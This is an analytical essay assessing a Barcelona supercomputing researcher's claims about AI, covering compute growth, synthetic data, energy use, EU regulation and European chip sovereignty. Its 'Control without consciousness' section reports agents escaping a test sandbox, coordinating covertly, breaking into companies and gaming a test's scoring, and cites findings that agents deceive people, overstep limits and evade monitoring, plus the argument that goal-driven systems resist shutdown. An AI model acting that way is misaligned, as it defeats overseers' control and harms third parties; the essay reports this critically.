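Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, listed features that scientific theories associate with consciousness. Like Torres, they judged that no AI system of the time was conscious, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with the listed features. The theories are disputed. Torres's view that present systems have no experience is reasonable, but by writing "impossible" he assumes an answer to a question that science has not settled.

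### The chessboard with an extra row

In his conversation with Rada, Torres also offered a chess program as proof that AI is basically stupid. The program beats everyone on the normal 8-by-8 board, but on an 8-by-9 board, he said, it can no longer play, and any average player would win.

The example fits AlphaZero, the program from Google's DeepMind that taught itself chess. Its network receives the position as a stack of 8-by-8 grids and scores each of 4,672 possible moves (73 kinds of move from each of 64 squares). The larger board has 72 squares, and the network has no input for the extra eight and no output for a move that starts there. It could not play on that board until someone rebuilt and retrained it.

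The limitation in Torres's example of a chessboard with an extra row comes from one particular design. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) trained a single network on Go boards of several sizes. The example applies even less to language models, which Hernández-Orallo described to TELOS as general tools that people can instruct in ordinary language. A user can explain the extra row in one sentence. The model may then play poorly or attempt illegal moves, but it can also write a conventional chess program for the new board, and Torres himself told Rada that machines already knew how to program. His example is still a valid warning that excellent results on one task may be a very poor guide to performance on the next.

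### Chips, data and exponential growth

In September 2023 El Periódico asked Torres how AI would develop over the next ten years. He replied that it had advanced by brute force and that he did not expect this exponential growth to continue, because there were not enough chips or data. Two months later he was more careful in Sales, saying that the growth in resources could not last much longer but that the pace of progress might surprise people again.

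His starting assumption that training needs double every three or four months probably overstates the growth. The passage in chapter 5 gives no source for the figure, but it closely resembles an older OpenAI estimate, which UNAM's *Computing hardware. The cost of training machines is becoming a problem* reports as a 300,000-fold increase between 2012 and 2018, or a doubling every three and a half months. Sevilla and Roldán (2024), at the research group Epoch AI, estimate that leading models' training needs have grown four to five times a year over the long run, or doubled every five or six months.

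Torres was right that the earlier pace of growth could not last, but so far he has been wrong that exponential growth would end. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is about tenfold over the two and a half years to mid-2026, whereas Torres's rate would have produced an increase of between 180-fold and 1,000-fold. His rate is for the training of individual systems, not chip sales, but training runs can outgrow the supply of chips only by taking an ever larger share of it.

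Progress in the models has not slowed as progress in chips has. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts new text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, the evaluator METR (2026) calculated from OpenAI's published figures that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to model size, data and computing power, would suggest a slowdown. The data come from one company and concern predictions of its own code, so they may not describe the whole field, but they fit Torres's remark about surprises much better than his forecast.

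He was also premature in telling El Periódico that developers had already used almost everything on the internet. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, about 30 times the size of GPT-3's entire dataset. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) projected that training sets would match the total stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032.

Torres did not think that synthetic data (text generated by AI) could fill the gap, and he called it contamination. If a model invents something and the next model trains on it, the falsehood becomes more likely to be repeated, and the extra text adds no new knowledge. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) demonstrated the danger with a series of models, each trained on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval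 architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Developers don't have to work that way. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of data. Models trained only on AI-rephrased web text did no better than those trained on ordinary web text. With large amounts of data, however, models trained on one-third rephrased and two-thirds ordinary text reached the same loss five to ten times faster. Textbook-style material that an AI had written from scratch gave worse results, some of which resembled the collapse Torres feared.

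Torres's claim that synthetic data adds no knowledge fails where a computer can check the answers. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) had a model attempt problems and rewarded it for correct final answers. Its score on a demanding American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent, although nobody had supplied worked solutions for this stage of training. Checking the answers provided the new information. AlphaZero had learned chess in much the same way, from games it played against itself.

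### What the textbook changes

Torres returned to several of these subjects in *Supercomputing for Artificial Intelligence*, first published in August 2025 and revised in January 2026. Its chapter *Introduction to Large Language Models* says that a model that gets very good at predicting text begins to pick up grammar, common sense, facts about the world "and even reasoning". This is close to Sutskever's argument and hard to reconcile with the opening of chapter 6 of the 2023 book. The same chapter describes agents that plan, use tools and correct their own mistakes. *Supercomputing Basics* goes further and calls AI an "autonomous collaborator" in science that proposes hypotheses and designs experiments, work that requires some grasp of cause and effect.

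Torres does not present this as a change of mind, and he still calls the trained model a statistical engine. Engineers also use words such as "comprehension" loosely. Even so, in the textbook he credits language models with abilities he had denied them two years earlier. The textbook has no chapter on consciousness or causality, and its final chapter, on the future of AI, discusses neither.

In *Looking Forward*, Torres names energy as the new bottleneck to AI's growth and warns of an "illusion of infinite scalability", the belief that more hardware will always bring more intelligence. He now says models have absorbed "a substantial fraction" of what people have written online, whereas in 2023 he said almost everything. He expects further gains to come increasingly from systems that act, observe the results and learn from them, an idea he takes from the AI researchers David Silver and Richard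 Sutton. Such systems generate their own training data, so his old objection to synthetic data no longer applies in every case. His main thesis has not changed. The textbook's preface calls training modern AI "fundamentally, a supercomputing problem", almost the same words as a heading in chapter 6 of the popular book.

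## Risks, regulation and Europe's own AI

Torres has a low opinion of machine intelligence but worries a good deal about how people use it. Chapter 7 has sections on black boxes, ethical use and social impact. Chapter 8, on whether people can do without AI, covers opportunities, regulation and European sovereignty. Torres gives the arguments behind these headings in his interviews and articles. In Món Empresarial, he answers chapter 8's question by saying that people would still be living in caves if they had refused each new technology.

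### Harms from present systems

Commercial secrecy is part of the black-box problem. Torres complained to Rada that ChatGPT was among the first advances in neural networks whose makers hid the data, algorithms and machines from other scientists. But disclosure would not solve the whole problem, because even researchers with full access to a model can explain only part of what it does. They can't read the reasons for a decision directly from billions of parameters. In Agenda Pública's *Mateo Valero* (2025), the BSC director complains that, for the first time, things nobody understands govern people.

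Torres's best illustration of AI as a neutral tool is image recognition. The software that helps doctors interpret scans also recognises faces, and he told Rada that China uses it to control its population. Catalonia had debated putting facial recognition cameras in prisons. He asked whether that was good or bad and left the answer to the public.

Bias fits the tool argument less well, because it can do harm even when everyone means well. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a program that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The program predicted patients' costs and used them to estimate how ill they were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so it underestimated Black patients' needs. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of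 the selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The designers' choice to predict costs could harm patients even when hospitals used the program as intended.

Torres told Rada that someone could use a recording of their interview to build a bot whose voice would fool his own mother. To guard against disinformation, he advised people to be critical, be careful with WhatsApp messages and rely on serious news channels. But being critical will not help his mother much if she can't hear the difference. She would need to ring him back, or the audio would need a reliable label.

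Torres expects enormous disruption to work. In TELOS he called it certain that millions of employees will have to retrain, and gave the "instructions engineer", who writes requests for AI systems, as an example of a new job. He told Rada that one screenwriter might supervise ten films instead of writing one, and that AI would take over the mechanical part of a doctor's work. He was not sure that this was bad, since his grandfather worked 80 hours a week and his son works 40. He thinks the difficulty lies in how society organises the change. Spanish history supports him. Machines made shorter hours possible, but workers had to fight for them, and the eight-hour day came by decree in 1919 after a strike that began at Barcelona's electricity company.

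The early evidence on jobs is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found a 13 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found practically no effect on the earnings or hours of Danish workers in jobs where chatbots had been adopted. Both studies cover the years before agents could do a day's work unaided, so they are a poor guide to what comes next. Still, the American result supports Torres's warning that his own students would feel the effect directly.

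Torres links jobs to the concentration of wealth. He told Rada that a few people own the AI business and are getting richer, and that this, together with easily made fake news, could produce a great social crisis. He also described the free release of ChatGPT as a massive experiment in which users gave their data in exchange for access.

### Ten million hours of Netflix

Torres was less worried about AI's electricity use. He told Rada that if Netflix's nearly ten million Spanish subscribers each watched for an hour, they would use as much electricity as training GPT-3 once.

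The comparison holds up. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson et al., 2021) estimates that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours, which falls between two estimates for ten million people streaming for an hour. Kamiya (2020), at the International Energy Agency, put an hour of streaming at about 0.077 kilowatt-hours per person, including the viewer's screen, or 770 megawatt-hours in total. The Carbon Trust (2021) put it at 0.188 kilowatt-hours, or 1,880 megawatt-hours in total.

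Torres's conclusion from it is now out of date. He said that training used the most energy but happened only once, and that the real problem was the digital world as a whole. Training runs have since grown. Meta reports that the largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million chip-hours to train on chips rated at 700 watts. That comes to about 21,600 megawatt-hours for the chips alone, or about 17 times the energy used to train GPT-3.

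Running the models now matters at least as much as training them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, and Google soon published a similar figure, 0.24 watt-hours, for a typical text request to Gemini. OpenAI was then handling about 2.5 billion requests a day. At Altman's figure, those requests used 850 megawatt-hours a day, so every day and a half they used as much energy as training GPT-3 had.

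One person's use remains small, since an hour of Netflix takes as much energy as roughly 225 such queries, but long tasks can use much more. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a request with 100,000 tokens of input could take around 40 watt-hours, and an agent may process that much text many times over. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024 and projected that their consumption would more than double by 2030, with AI as the main cause. Valero argues in his conversation with Agenda Pública that the machines make up for the energy they use by helping to produce better designs, such as wind turbines that are 15 to 20 per cent more efficient. That may be true of BSC's simulations, but the argument is hard to extend to a chatbot.

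### A medicines agency for AI

Torres wants AI regulation in force as soon as possible and cites the European Medicines Agency as an example. He argues that no advanced society would now do without a body that controls the production, distribution and use of drugs. He would also regulate the effects of AI, including those on employment.

Before a company can sell a medicine in Europe, it must show in trials that the drug works for a stated condition and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Chatbots would be difficult to regulate this way, because the same model drafts letters, writes programs and gives medical advice, and nobody can run a trial for every use.

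The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach and sorts systems by risk. The 2023 draft, which El Periódico described beside its interview with Torres, banned some uses outright, such as biometric databases that classify people by race or religion. It set heavy duties for high-risk systems, such as those that assess borrowers, while its rules for chatbots mainly required transparency. Caterina Rodelli of the campaign group Access Now objected that companies could decide for themselves whether their systems were high-risk, which in her view would make the law useless. The final Act kept a version of that provision. It also added duties for general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess serious risks and report incidents, but they do not need the kind of licence a drug company needs.

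The AI Act has taken effect more slowly than Torres's "as soon as possible". It entered into force in August 2024, its first bans applied from February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but a few days before the deadline an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment also banned apps that produce fake nude images of real people, with effect from 2 December 2026. Spain has its own supervisory agency, AESIA, which Innovaspain's *Anuario de la Innovación en España Especial IA* presents as a pioneer. The agency supervises under the Act and does not approve models before release.

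The Act also leaves out autonomous weapons, the use of AI that Torres most wants to ban. He told Rada that he was strongly antimilitarist and that nobody should be allowed to make such weapons, and he suggested that Europe was heading towards prohibitions of this sort. Europe was doing so for facial recognition, but López Oneto (2024), a legal scholar, pointed out that the AI bill excluded weapon systems and that no specific treaty covered them. In *Hacia un marco ético para las guerras algorítmicas*, Escriña (2025) described machines able to identify, select and attack targets, and blamed competition between the great powers for the continuing lack of rules.

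Torres has been inconsistent about how far the ban should go. He told El Periódico that military applications of AI should be prohibited, which would include logistics and intelligence work. Valero told Agenda Pública in 2025 that BSC had decided to develop dual-use technology for national and European security and considered this an obligation. The broad ban would presumably stop some of the work at BSC, Torres's own centre, but a ban on weapons that choose their own targets would not necessarily do so.

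### Control without consciousness

Rada asked whether AI might one day regulate itself. Torres replied that the question assumed a self-aware machine, which does not exist. He did not dismiss such worries altogether, but wanted people to focus first on more imminent ones, because existing technology could already do terrible things. He also said he saw no problem with AI as long as it stayed under human control.

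Most of the argument depends on that condition, and little of it depends on consciousness. Stuart Russell, whom Torres cites on the Einsteins that AI still needs, makes this point in *Human Compatible* (2019). Suppose an expert reads a program and correctly predicts that it will form and carry out a plan that destroys humanity. Learning that the program is also conscious would not change the prediction. The danger depends on whether a system can find effective means to its goal, and whether the goal is the one people intended. Even without a fear of death, a system that pursues almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't finish the task once it is off.

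A case of this kind occurred in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents were taking a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack over several days. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that about 700 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, worked together to achieve what none could have achieved alone. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

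OpenAI lost control of those agents for a time, whether or not they felt anything. The incident also fits poorly with Torres's comparison of AI to a tool, because the users wanted a test result and had not asked for a break-in. Torres could fairly answer that people built the test environment and failed to secure it.

It was still a long way from machines taking power. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), which predates the disclosure, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish them, or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. Monitoring caught many harmful actions, although agents could sometimes disable or fool it. Torres was therefore reasonable in 2024 to put present harms first, but by 2026 those harms included loss of control, at least in this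 limited form.

Other Spanish writers for general readers take the prospect of superior machines more seriously. In 2024 Carlos Fenollosa, an entrepreneur and lecturer in Barcelona, published *La singularidad*, named after the point at which machines surpass human intelligence. According to *Reseña bibliográfica del libro La singularidad* (Madrigal Torres and Carro Sancristóbal, 2025), he dates the beginning of the singularity to 2024 and associates it with machines that can improve themselves. Still, he concludes that AI should complement people and that those who know how to use it will have the advantage at work, a view similar to Torres's. But if machines come to exceed people in autonomy as well as ability, as Fenollosa expects, it is not obvious why skilled users would stay in charge.

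In *¿Ética para máquinas?*, the physicist José Ignacio Latorre (2026) writes that a person born today will be less intelligent than the machines around them, so people must build ethical principles into those machines. Torres believes AI can't tell good from evil, and he relies instead on laws that bind the people who use it.

### Who gains from a slowdown

When asked whether development should slow, Torres said no, but added that AI must not have absolute autonomy and that the habit of trying things out and seeing what happens could not continue. These answers are in tension, because requiring companies to test a system before releasing it delays the release, just as drug approval delays drugs. Torres opposes a general halt, but his AI agency, modelled on medicines regulation, would in practice delay some products.

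Torres distrusted the best-known demand for a halt, the moratorium letter of March 2023, because Elon Musk had signed it. He told Rada that Musk was at the same time asking Nvidia for thousands of chips of a type that had not yet reached BSC. Musk had registered his own AI company earlier that month. Torres also wondered why Altman had gone into the business if he was so worried. He said it was speculation to claim that the industry wanted rules that suited it, but agreed that limits on acquiring what the leading companies already have would keep them dominant.

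Musk's conduct is a good reason to distrust him, but it is weak evidence about the letter, which Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, had also signed without a rival chatbot to sell. A laboratory may also sincerely fear what it builds, because it faces the dilemma in the Axios headline. If two laboratories both slow down, they keep their positions and gain time for safety work. If only one does, it loses customers and researchers while the other goes on creating the danger. Both therefore race, even if they would prefer to slow down together, and both may honestly ask a government to impose limits on them. But a company that only wanted to hold back its competitors would behave in much the same way.

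By 2026, more people inside the industry were calling for ways to slow AI development. In June, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reported Anthropic's proposal for a coordinated pause or slowdown. The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July. It had more than 1,200 signatures the next day, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), and 1,324 by the time of Willison's post (2026). Its signatories asked for less than those of the 2023 letter. They wanted American support for an international effort to develop the technical and political means to slow automated AI development deliberately, but set no date for using them. Altman, shaken by his own agents' break-in, said that the pace might have to be adjusted to give society time.

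Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most detailed proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) lists his measures: compulsory risk assessments, independent audits with evaluators inside the companies, a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a new model to help build the next one, and government power to block training or release. With that last power, the United States would come closer to Torres's medicines agency than the EU does under its own law.

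David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and a venture capitalist with his own interests in the matter, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. In September he had told the laboratories to slow down by themselves if they wished and to stop asking for something in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Sacks would rely on product liability, under which companies pay for the damage they cause. The EU is also adding strict liability rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026. But compensation comes after the damage, and a large enough accident could cost more than any company can pay.

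The measures should be judged separately because they do not all favour the same companies. The waiting period would most disadvantage laboratories whose models already speed up their research, including Anthropic. Rich companies can afford audits more easily than newcomers can, so audits could protect the leaders unless small developers were exempt. Anthropic's call for a crackdown on distillation, in which one company trains its model on another's outputs, most clearly favours the leaders.

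Support has also come from people with no AI company to protect. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators behind three state AI safety laws urged the laboratories to agree on a common pace. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) takes a position close to Torres's, that governments should regulate and should not let Anthropic and OpenAI design the solution. Torres's suspicion is a good argument for leaving that work to governments, but a weak one against slowing down.

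### The referee and the team

Torres wants Europe to have technological sovereignty, the ability to build and run AI on its own computers and chips. He told Rada that American models carry the morals and biases of the data their makers chose. If Europeans want models with different values, they must train their own, which requires supercomputers. Europe had three large ones: LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy and MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona. Even these run on chips from Californian companies such as Nvidia and Intel, so he argued that Europe must design chips as well. Borrowing an image from Valero, he said Europeans are now refereeing a match they are not playing.

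Torres greatly overstated Europe's capacity when he told Rada that the three machines were as large as those of any of the Californian companies. A few days before the interview appeared, Meta had announced two clusters of 24,576 accelerator chips each, while MareNostrum 5 has 4,480. Training the largest Llama 3.1 on MareNostrum 5 would occupy its whole AI section for about 287 days. Valero told Agenda Pública that BSC has only 20 per cent of the machine's time, and researchers from elsewhere compete for the rest. With its 20 per cent, BSC would need nearly four years to train the model.

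The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training of DeepSeek-V3, a more efficient model released in December 2024, took 2.79 million chip-hours on chips comparable to Barcelona's. MareNostrum 5 could supply that in about 26 days. The figure excludes earlier experiments, but it suggests that Europe lacked other things besides hardware. BSC has used the machine to train ALIA, a Spanish public model with 40 billion parameters that covers 35 European languages. In describing the purpose of such projects to Rada, Torres had said that doctors in Barcelona write their reports in Catalan, Spanish or English, and that a model could interpret them all.

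Futurium's *The Physics of Sovereignty and the Industrial Architecture of European Intelligence* says that Europe regulates AI but has not produced competitive developers of its own. This exaggerates only slightly. Europe has Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, but the leading models are still American and the best downloadable ones are mostly Chinese. Downloading a model is a cheaper way to gain some independence. A hospital can run one on its own computers and retrain it on its own records without sending data abroad, though it still depends on foreign developers for the next version.

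The journalist Sergi Vicente, quoted in Ara's *Europe lacks (artificial) intelligence* (2025), doubts the goal itself and thinks Europe should accept the role of consumer and put a price on its data. *A Br(AI)ghter Future for the EU?* (2026), from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, objects that the EU talks of European values while largely copying the American emphasis on computing infrastructure, with much less money. Dans (2026) argues in *Europa quiere soberanía tecnológica… pero sigue alquilando su futuro* that sovereignty is still more aspiration than fact, because Europe also relies on American cloud services, operating systems and development platforms. More supercomputers would not end that reliance. The United States also depends on Europe in one respect, since the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

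BSC, which produced Torres's book, stands to gain from the policy the book recommends. It operates MareNostrum 5 and is a founding partner of OpenChip, a Barcelona company that designs processors. At the book's launch, according to BSC, Valero called for more European supercomputers built with European chips. By 2025 he was also asking for market protection, and promised that Europe could then have the world's best chips within ten years. He hopes that MareNostrum 6 will contain a chip from Barcelona, but concedes that the first ones won't match Nvidia's. A protected market would leave European researchers paying for weaker machines in the meantime, and BSC may underrate that cost because it has a stake in a chip company.

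Policy has moved closer to BSC's position. In June 2026 the European Commission presented a technological sovereignty package covering semiconductors, AI, cloud computing and open-source software, according to Universitat de Lleida's *La Unió Europea reforça la seva autonomia digital* (2026). Telefónica and Fujitsu will carry out a €129 million AI upgrade of MareNostrum 5, according to Lisboeta.news' *European supercomputer optimised for artificial intelligence with Portuguese involvement* (2026). Valero's larger ambition is one of the EU's planned "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 accelerator chips. In 2025 Spain proposed a site for one at Móra la Nova, in southern Catalonia. Valero put the budget at €20 billion for four, or €5 billion each, nearly forty times the cost of the MareNostrum 5 upgrade.
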